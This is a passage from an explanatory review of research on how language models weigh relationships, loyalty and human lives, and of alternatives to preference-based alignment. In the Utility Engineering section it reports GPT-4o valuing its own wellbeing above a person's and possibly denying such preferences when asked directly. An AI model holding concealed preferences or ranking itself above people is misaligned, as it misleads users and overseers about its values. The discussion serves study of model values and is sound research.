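|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.2 | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek models | 7.2 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| OpenAI models | 6.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic models | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Meta models | 4.9 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| Mistral models | 4.5 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
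| Qwen models | 3.1 | 5.8 | 12.9 |

A close relationship influenced people most, while consequences influenced every company's models most. The largest open models came close to matching people, with a rise of 10.7 points for relatives and friends.

The comparison is rough, because the models' averages come from 108 dilemmas and the people's from only 20. The human figure of 12.2 has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 19 points, which includes half of the company averages. People also answered by gut feeling, as instructed, and might have favoured their families less after some thought.

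Models and people also differed over which dilemmas a relationship affected most. Sauter and Schirmer took the model from each company that best matched people overall, and compared how the model and people ranked the dilemmas by how much a relationship mattered. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.43 for Llama 3.1 70B.

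### Predicting loyalty without acting on it

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gives evidence that a model may give relationships little weight even when it has learned how much they matter to people. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes range from padding a travel claim by 20 dollars to beating a person so badly that they need hospital care. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, answered three questions about each case: whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?"

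On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90% of the time, but predicted that people would report only about half of the crimes. For example, when a best friend had burgled a house, o3-mini judged that reporting the burglary was right but predicted that loyalty would keep many people silent. Closer relationships reduced reporting in the answers to all three questions, but much more in the predictions.

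The third question is odd, though, because the culprit is the witness's friend or brother and has no connection to the model, so a model could reasonably answer as an outsider. The human check is also weak. Four annotators judged 80 cases, and their answers followed the same general pattern as the models' predictions, but they judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. The experiment gives good evidence that the models distinguish loyalty from what they treat as right, but much weaker evidence that they predict human loyalty accurately.

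### Growth and connection in everyday advice

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 everyday dilemmas posted on Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped 2,288 such values under four headings. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each chose one option per dilemma without explaining why.

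Chen and colleagues scored each value by averaging the rates at which a model chose it over each of the other three. All three models consistently favoured "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection". If the woman abroad had to choose between a training course and three months with her mother, a model following this pattern would favour the course.

About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so position explains little of the result. A more serious problem is that the study compares models with one another but not with human advisers, who might also have favoured growth. People who ask strangers about a friendship may also already have good reasons to leave it. Reducing each option to one value leaves out much about motive, since the woman might go home for love, from duty, or because she is tired of cleaning wards.

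An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this finding. In *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 3,302 dilemmas that became harder over five steps. The models consistently favoured care, and most of them ranked loyalty last of six values. But "care" in that study mainly means preventing harm, which a model can favour without giving any weight to a particular friendship. The two studies are compatible if models protect people in general more readily than they protect ties between particular people.

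### Patients with dependants

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank and number of dependants (none, one or two). Each model made the same 14 choices 60 times, and the researchers compared its answers with those of people who had faced the same choices in an earlier study.

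Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they often disagreed with people about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with *fewer* dependants, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models preferred the patient with more dependants if nothing else differed, but their choices departed from people's when age or drinking differed too. None of the patients was related to whoever made the choice, so this experiment tests concern for a patient's dependants, not favouritism towards one's own family.

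The models' choices also varied much less than people's. On average, 17% of people chose against the majority in a given case, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When given a way to avoid choosing, such as tossing a coin, the models used it far less than people did.

Some of this uniformity is unsurprising, because running one model 60 times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning 60 people. But the uniformity would matter if many hospitals used the same model, because a patient it ranked second in one hospital would probably come second in the others.

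### Whether the choices form a ranking

These studies describe models as ranking one value above another. That makes sense only if a model's choices are transitive, meaning that if it chooses A over B and B over C, it also chooses A over C.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Grok. The models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and picked the worse one. Each of the five models judged six sets of descriptions, each shown in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices in total. In 36 of the 60, a single ranking matched the model's favoured option in every pair. The model followed a ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 90% for every pair, in only eight.

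Reversing which description came first changed either the ranking or the way the choices failed to form one in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but even its results changed in three of six comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models suddenly had tidy rankings, with physical harm the worst and disloyalty the least bad. None of the averaged rankings for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok matched any of the rankings from that model's separate sets. An invented example shows how averaging can create an order. The figures are how often a model judges the first kind of wrong to be worse:

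| | Harm worse than cheating | Cheating worse than disloyalty | Harm worse than disloyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| Second set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 55% | 65% |

In the first set, harm is worse than cheating, cheating is worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty is worse than harm. The second set reverses all three comparisons. Yet the averages give a clear ranking of harm, cheating and disloyalty.

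In an earlier experiment, most people also ranked physical harm first and disloyalty last, so language models are not unusual in placing loyalty low on a list of principles. People and models may differ only when the loyalty is to a particular person, such as a sister. The models in this test had to answer without reasoning first, which could have made their choices less stable.

### Exchange rates between lives

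In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a language model's whole utility function rather than only a ranking. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle, and tested 23 models. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B", and it answered each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order.

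They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(model picks *x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²] )

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, converts the gap between two utilities into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap as large as the combined spread gives 84%. The Bradley-Terry formula in reward models also converts a gap into a probability.

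To compare lives, they varied the number *N* of people in each country and fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Here *a* is how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, and *b* is the utility of a single life. Two groups are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two countries have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by *g*, the exchange rate between them is exp(*g*/*a*). For example, if *g* is 2.3 and *a* is 1, about ten lives in the country with the lower *b* count for as much as one life in the other.

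By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

### Does forced choice create the trade-offs?

Models have to answer a forced choice, but their answers are consistent enough to fit a utility function, which random answers would not be. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with a simulated model that picked A or B at random. The fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of its choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure in June on seven newer models, with outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, and predicted 94.4% of such choices on average. These averages don't rule out order effects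 like those Wasson and colleagues found, because the method pools answers from both orders of the options.

The exchange rates also assume that any two outcomes can be compared, since a model has no way to answer that they can't or shouldn't be. If it always picked the outcome listed first, pooling the two orders would give 50%, and the analysis would count the outcomes as equally good. Forced choice therefore hides any refusal to compare, but on its own it would tend to make lives look equal, so it can't explain why GPT-4o valued them unequally.

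The logarithmic curve has no upper limit, so enough lives in one country will always outweigh any number in another. A curve that levelled off, like the one for the daughter's savings, would allow some losses that nothing could make up for. The logarithmic curve also produces enormous exchange rates when a model barely responds to numbers. With the same gap of 2.3, an *a* of 0.5 gives a rate of about 100, and an *a* of 0.1 gives about ten billion. Mazeika and colleagues calculated one rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ between the wellbeing of particular individuals, which is better read as a sign that the method has broken down than as a real exchange rate.

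The results also depend on how the question is worded. Preferring one report about the world to another is different from offering to sacrifice someone. Critics soon reworded the question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the researchers replied that letting a model reason before it answered also brought the rates much closer to one life for one life. Newer models have still shown unequal rates. In an October 2025 blog post, *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly even-handed across race and sex.

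A different test suggests that a model's prices depend on how someone asks for them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wanted in a flight, flat or hotel. A model could be asked to put a dollar value on each of two flights, or to name the price change that would make them equally attractive. The two methods should agree, but the answers persistently conflicted. A system managing the woman's money could therefore put two different prices on the same month at home.

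Forced choice doesn't create the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found. But their method assumes that everything has an exchange rate and then estimates that rate, so it can't detect when a model, or a person, treats a trade-off as taboo.

### What might cause the gap

If models give close relationships less weight than people do, the cause is probably not a lack of knowledge. Their training text contains a lot about loyalty, which lets them predict that people will protect their friends. They can also imitate unfamiliar customs. In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) gave GPT-3.5 profiles of six small-scale societies, compiled from web pages, and had it play economic games as a member of each. It played more selfishly as a Machiguenga than as an Aché forager from Paraguay, which broadly matches what anthropologists have observed.

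This may be partly recall, since the web pages and the training text could both have described the original experiments. The six societies also did not include the Au or the Gnau, so the study can't show whether GPT-3.5 would have refused an offer for being too generous.

Preference training is a plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect. Sauter and Schirmer compared three models built on the same base, Mistral 7B, and found that they differed considerably in how well their shifts matched people's, so something in their later training must matter. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* compared four versions of the open model OLMo. The versions chose to report between 53% and 99% of crimes, and predicted that people would report between 11% and 78%. One version reversed the usual gap, reporting 60% of crimes itself but predicting that people would report 75%. All four versions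 had already been through later training, so the comparison can't show what that training added. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after its preference training to find out.

Sauter and Schirmer found that they could strengthen or weaken Llama 3.1 8B's response to relationships by altering its internal activity while it answered. Written instructions also worked, though less predictably. The weight a model gives to a relative may therefore be little more than a default that can be changed.

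A model trained to answer as an assistant, with no family of its own, might ignore kinship for that reason alone, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. There is some evidence that the assistant role can't be the full explanation. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models played characters in scenarios based partly on Fiske's relational models, such as two former colleagues meeting after one of them has become rich. Human annotators cast 17,676 votes and explained their judgements. Six of the ten most common topics in their explanations concerned what the characters did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that models understand social situations better than they act in them.

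The models were playing friends and colleagues, so the assistant's role can't explain that weakness. However, the annotators were judging social skill, such as whether a character calmed a conflict, and a socially clumsy friend can still be loyal. A better test would give a model the same dilemma three times, as an assistant, as the woman's sister and as her adviser.

### Is the gap a fault?

A model whose judgements about relationships matched people's more closely would not necessarily be better. Favouring family can be unjust, such as when an official gives a cousin a job, and an adviser often never hears from the person harmed. If a woman asked whether to report her brother for beating a man so badly that he needed hospital treatment, a model that advised silence out of loyalty would fail the victim. Most people's preference for kidney patients with dependants is also disputable, because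 it disadvantages patients without them for a reason unrelated to their health.

Impartiality also suits an adviser that serves strangers on both sides of a quarrel. The woman and her brother might consult the same model about the same 300 dollars, and neither would want it to favour the other. But being impartial between users doesn't require ignoring what a user owes to someone else. A family doctor has no more duty to the woman's mother than to any other patient, yet can still understand why the woman would give up a month's pay to sit with her. A model could do the same without having loyalties of its own.

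Most of these experiments record only which option a model picks, so they don't show whether a model that picks "report him" is stating its own rule or advising a sister who will have to live with the result. Suppose a woman learns that her brother has padded a travel claim by 200 dollars. A company that uses a model to check expenses would want it to flag the claim whoever made it. But if the woman asks a model for advice, a good answer would take into account that he is her brother, and might suggest that she first get him to pay the money back.

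Sauter and Schirmer similarly distinguish a legal system, which may need to hold to its rules, from a personal assistant, which may need to respond to relationships. They leave open which relationships should count and how much. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* adds that consistently giving loyalty little weight may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective", because some traditions treat duties to particular people as central to morality.

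The stronger reason for concern is that many people consult the same few models. An aunt might tell the woman to go home and a colleague might tell her to take the training course, but she knows what each of them cares about and can weigh their advice accordingly. A model that favours growth in most such cases gives the same advice to daughters from very different families, and few of them will know that it leans that way.

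## Alignment targets other than preferences

A developer who thinks a model favours growth too strongly could retrain it to match people's average choices. This would make the model less unusual, but the average choice can still be wrong for a particular daughter. Several researchers would rather align AI systems with something other than preferences, such as the norms of a role, a set of written principles or the practices of a community.

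One example can help compare their proposals. The woman has 400 dollars left each month and gives 300 of it to her brother. He now asks for all 400, because their mother shouldn't be alone any more and a neighbour would sit with her on weekdays for 100 dollars a month. If the woman agrees, she can save nothing for her house. She asks an AI assistant what to do.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the four theses of preferentism, reject them, and propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its role instead. A system that sorts receipts needs only the standards of a bookkeeper, while a general assistant needs those of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant should not assume that it knows what the user values, or that what she wants in one setting is what she wants in another. It should recognise that some choices are hard and leave them to her. It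 should put her values ahead of a passing request, while allowing those values to change. It should also respect other people, so it would not help her cheat her brother.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this. Raters in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, so they are judging how an assistant should behave rather than reporting what they want for themselves.

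An assistant that met these standards would ask what the brother and his wife can contribute, work out what each sum would mean for the house, and admit that it can't say which option is best. It would not treat six years of transfers as an instruction to send more. This approach is sensible, but a woman who has been awake for three nights may want an answer, and a good friend might give her one.

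To help her decide, the assistant needs some idea of how she makes decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages, called "evaluate, commensurate, decide". She first evaluates each option separately by each thing she cares about. She then commensurates, which means combining the separate verdicts into a ranking as far as she can. Finally she picks an option using that ranking, which may have gaps. Her evaluations might look like this:

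| What she sends each month | Her mother on weekdays | Her brother's request | Her house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars | Has company every day | She agrees in full | Never |
| 350 dollars | Has company about half the time | She meets him halfway | In 32 years |
| 300 dollars | Is alone | She refuses | In 16 years |

If she puts her mother first, she sends 400. If her mother must have company on some days and the house matters most after that, she sends 350. Without such a rule, the options stay unranked, because anything that brings the house closer leaves her mother alone for longer.

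Her choice would not show which rule she had followed. Suppose she sends 350 and the neighbour then doubles her price. A daughter who insists on some company would send 400 to keep the same days, while one who had weighed company against the house might let the neighbour go. Asking her would be quicker than waiting for the price to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could help interpret her answer, though on their own they would be poor models of people.

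The three-stage model does much of what a richer utility function does, but it keeps the evaluations separate and allows an incomplete ranking. Some of its parts exist, such as learning methods that track several rewards at once, but the full model is still a research agenda.

### Settling the norms by agreement

A bank clerk, a priest and a family doctor would give the woman different advice, and each could be good at their job, so someone has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a system affects to negotiate its norms, with different norms for different systems.

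The traditional alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's ranking does too, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. If people also agree about how likely the outcomes are, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

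*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each person equally likely.

Suppose a rule says that assistants should urge migrants to keep sending money home. A thousand people in the home towns would gain 1 point each, and a hundred migrants would lose 8 points each. If we add up the gains and losses, the total is 1,000 − 800 = 200, so the rule passes. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, a rule passes only if no one could reasonably reject it, and we compare people's complaints one at a time. A migrant who would lose 8 points has a stronger complaint than anyone who would miss out on 1, so the rule fails.

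But if ten of those thousand people are frail mothers who use the money for medicine worth 20 points to each of them, each has a stronger complaint than any migrant, and the rule passes again. The result depends on who takes part and who estimates the losses. A mother too ill to attend needs a representative, and the obvious candidate is her son, who is asking for the money.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say, or even a veto, to the people a decision affects most. For example, writers could refuse to let a model copy their short stories, even if most users might enjoy it. Someone still has to choose who counts as most affected. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this is a governance problem that better engineering alone can't solve. A system can have a clear objective and pursue it openly, yet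 still serve one group while harming another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and would let affected communities keep contesting the answer.

### Written constitutions and model specifications

Large AI companies already write down principles for their models. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes one way to train a model on such principles. First, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. Developers train a preference model on these choices and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The second stage therefore still uses preferences, but a model supplies them instead of people.

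In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request, and to avoid both flattery and paternalism. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In October 2025 the company added a section on real-world ties, which says the models should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

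These passages are mainly about the risk that a user will rely on an AI system instead of other people, and they offer little guidance on how much a sister owes her brother. An assistant that followed them would probably ask the woman how she is coping, avoid lecturing her and encourage her to talk to her family. But "long-term flourishing" could mean having a house of her own or having a clear conscience when her mother dies. The assistant would have to choose one of these readings or ask her which she meant.

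Companies could let the public write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. Nobody in the woman's home town had a vote, and the votes were themselves preferences about principles. A defender can fairly say that judging how an assistant should treat everyone is different from picking the answer one likes. But a majority that can overlook what a minority owes its parents when comparing answers can also do so when comparing principles.

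### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences and plain text are both inadequate as alignment targets. Preferences don't show whether someone chose freely or under pressure. Plain text can include anything, even a political slogan, and gives no structure for reasoning about a new case. For example, a moderation system with a vague rule against slurs may ban members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

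Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would restrict what can count as a value much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without choosing anyone's values for them. Such a model should distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing wants, represent norms that people share, and include the reasons behind a value so that a system can apply it in new situations. The researchers also want institutions to use these models. At present, a company translates a user's wish for connection into a count of daily users, which then becomes quarterly revenue for investors.

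A thick entry for the woman might state that she sends money so that her mother never has to ask the neighbours for food. An assistant that knew this could see a problem with the brother's plan that the amounts don't show, and ask whether her mother would be ashamed to have a neighbour paid to sit with her.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical. Three members of the same team, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, had tried out one version in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what they would pay attention to in a difficult situation. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether they had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph that points towards the values judged wiser. About 89% of participants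 thought the result fair, even if others had not judged their own value the wisest.

These judgements are more informative than a choice between two answers, because developers can see which values people were comparing. But someone still has to combine these comparisons. If 60% of people think it is wiser to put one's mother first than to protect one's own future, developers face the same questions as with a 60–40 split over hiring a carer. Some participants may come from families where protecting one's own future is wiser, and others may think neither value is wiser.

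What counts as a value is also contentious. Edelman and colleagues want to include what most people would recognise as legitimate, such as love, responsibility and keeping promises. A younger sister's obedience to her brother is harder to classify. Many people in her home town might call it a virtue, while her colleagues at the hospital might call it pressure, and a model that has to separate values from pressure can't classify it in a way that fits both views.

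### Tracking a community's norms

Written principles also need people to interpret them. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that a constitution makes little sense without institutions that settle what its general terms require, as courts do for "due process". Norms also change, as they did for wearing masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hadfield thinks developers should build systems with "normative competence", the ability to enter a community, work out what it currently accepts and notice when that changes. This would replace attempts to extract values from people's heads or from documents and put them into models.

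For example, a newcomer to a foragers' camp might learn that everyone is supposed to help get food. Hadfield adds that anyone present when there is food gets to eat, including those who didn't help. A newcomer who knew only the first rule might send away a hungry man who hadn't helped. One who had watched Tsab hide his snuff tin would also know that people may keep something back if nobody sees it.

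Hadfield's laboratory has been testing whether AI agents that join a simulated group learn its rules better if they pay special attention to what the others punish. Some of the rules are "silly rules", which directly benefit no one and so are hard to guess. The simulated groups are much simpler than a real town. The team is also exploring how juries of ordinary citizens could judge AI behaviour as part of training. In August 2025 Hadfield described these projects as ongoing.

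A normatively competent assistant could give the woman practical advice. It might find that nobody in the town would criticise her for paying the neighbour directly, or that people accept "I have no cash until March" but not a plain refusal. The West African factory workers who refused requests with excuses others would accept already had this kind of knowledge.

However, punishment shows what people can get away with, which may differ from what they owe. If the town shuns daughters who stop sending money but forgives sons, a competent assistant will learn this double standard accurately. If it then urges a daughter to keep sending money, it helps enforce the double standard. Hadfield accepts that some communities are terrible but calls this a human problem. On this view, researchers who put their own idea of good values into AI systems would be acting undemocratically, and the result would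 be unstable.

That is a reasonable answer to who should make a society's rules, but it doesn't tell the assistant what to say to the woman. She also belongs to more than one community, since she lives in a foreign city and works in a hospital where people may think she has already given enough. If the assistant follows one community's norms, it overrules another's. It would be safer for the assistant to use what it knows of the town to predict how people there will react, and let her decide how much their reaction should count.

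### What anthropologists propose

Anthropology might offer a method, since anthropologists have long experience of learning other people's norms. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) calls for "thick alignment", a term from the sociologist Alondra Nelson. This approach would consider the context that gives behaviour its meaning. Communities would gain the authority to interpret their own values, developers would protect some things from optimisation, and accountability would extend across generations.

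Schmer-Galunder thinks that optimisation works well for delivery routes but damages relationships. For instance, a system that removed the delay before a return gift would turn the gift into a payment. On this view, an assistant should not search for the best way to divide the woman's 400 dollars between her brother and her house. The warning is good, but she still has to send some amount on the first of the month.

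Anthropological fieldwork usually takes one to three years, and Schmer-Galunder concedes that it is an impractical way to align AI. Spending two years in each of a thousand communities would take 2,000 person-years, and some of the findings would be out of date before the last team finished. Anthropologists are also not neutral spokespeople. Schmer-Galunder points out that they developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial governments and imposed categories on people who had no part in making them. Schmer-Galunder ends the paper by offering "not a roadmap but a reorientation", and likewise promises a reframing rather than technical fixes in *Anthropology for AI*.

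Thickness is also hard to measure. Smart and colleagues audited alignment research and classed 66% of the papers as having a thin account of values and 3% as having a thick one, but their readers agreed on this only 52.8% of the time. Smart and colleagues also recommend reading the prompts and answers in preference datasets, which is easier. Many are nearly nonsensical, and raters have to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

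In *Economic Anthropology in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Sheldon and Kumar (2024) trained two versions of a model, named after scholars of economic life. CALLON had only the standard training, while MAUSS had further training on structuralist, Marxist and feminist studies, with extra weight on the Kula and the water temples of Bali. They asked both about climate change and sustainable development. CALLON's answers emphasised how fragile economies outside the market are and used the language of personal choice. MAUSS's answers emphasised how well such economies adapt and gave more credit to the work of raising and sustaining people.

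MAUSS might therefore account for the unpaid care the brother's wife already gives his mother, which a budgeting tool would probably miss. It might also be slow to detect that the woman is tired of supporting everyone. Sheldon and Kumar call the pair "toy models" and warn against treating their answers as facts about real people. A model trained on anthropology unsurprisingly sounds more like an anthropologist, but the experiment didn't measure whether its advice was better. A stronger test would give both models the brother's request and have people from the town, including women who had left, judge the replies.

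### What developers owe their users

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, begins with the company that controls the assistant, while the proposals above concern how the assistant should behave. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over important interests of someone who can't easily check how that power is used, and must act for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. The user can't inspect the assistant's training, and the company can change the assistant at any time.

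The developer then owes her loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A companion app would have to do more to meet these duties than an office tool, but the duties would already apply to a general assistant that someone has used for months and told about her life. Lange uses the duties to derive rules for how companies pursue user engagement, monitor harm, revise their systems and disclose important changes. These rules apply to institutions, so they don't require a new training method.

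Suppose the woman's assistant belongs to a bank that earns more when she saves than when she sends money home. Training the assistant to favour saving would breach the bank's duty of loyalty, even if saving were right for her. The bank would have to remove the conflict of interest, neutralise it or stop giving such advice. If an update made the assistant less likely to support requests from her family, candour would require the bank to tell her.

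These duties would give her better reason to trust the advice, but they don't determine what the advice should be. Loyalty to her doesn't have to mean taking her side against her brother, because she may want to be a good sister. If he uses the same assistant, its developer owes him loyalty too, and Lange leaves conflicts between users to later work. The mother doesn't use an assistant, so the developer has no fiduciary duty to her.

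A company could also meet high standards in every reply and still harm someone over time. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) propose "relational impact assessments", which would examine the relationship that builds up between a person and an AI system. Their framework, Relate, is mainly about the moral standing of AI systems, but the assessments don't depend on whether a system is conscious. Pasandi and Pasandi include a sample assessment of a companion app and cite evidence that users' mental health suffered after the company behind one such app, Replika, changed the app's personality without their agreement.

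Assessors could extend the idea to a user's other relationships. After six months of patient, sympathetic replies, the woman might talk to the assistant every night and to her brother once a month. No single reply would show this, but a record of her calls could. Assessors would need to interpret that record, since she might call her brother less often because the neighbour's visits have made her less anxious. They would also need to see months of private conversations, which many users would reasonably refuse to share.

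### Preferences as one source of evidence

Critics of preferentism still want developers to take preferences into account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward function for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality. They also expect a general assistant to learn each user's preferences. But they treat a preference as evidence of what someone values, and other evidence can outweigh it.

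Evidence from people's choices is worth keeping because it can contradict those who claim to speak for them. In the Kenyan villages where women paid to hide their winnings, a visitor who asked only what the community expected might have learned that women share with their relatives, but missed that some of them found this a burden. A user can also change her mind in a day, whereas writing a new constitution or doing more fieldwork takes much longer. And if an assistant is wrong about what a good sister does, a user's refusal to follow its advice may be the first sign of the mistake.

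An assistant could combine a choice with other evidence, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the assistant initially considers it equally likely that the woman accepts her duty to her family and that she gives only to avoid gossip. She then gets a pay rise that nobody at home knows about, and sends part of it to her brother. If 60% of women who accept the duty would do this, and 20% of those who fear gossip would, the odds that she accepts it rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. She also says that she wants to help. If 90% of women who accept the duty would say so, and 60% of those who fear gossip would, the odds rise to 4.5:1, or about 82%.

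The assistant gave her choice more weight than her words here because it assumed that many women who fear gossip would say the same thing. That assumption has to come from another source, perhaps an ethnographer or women who have been in her position. With different assumptions, the assistant could have given her words more weight.

The 82% estimates her motive, so even if it is right, it can't show whether another 100 dollars is too much to ask. That depends partly on what her brother and his wife already do, and on whether her mother wants the neighbour there. The assistant should suggest that she ring her brother, his wife and her mother before she decides how much to send.
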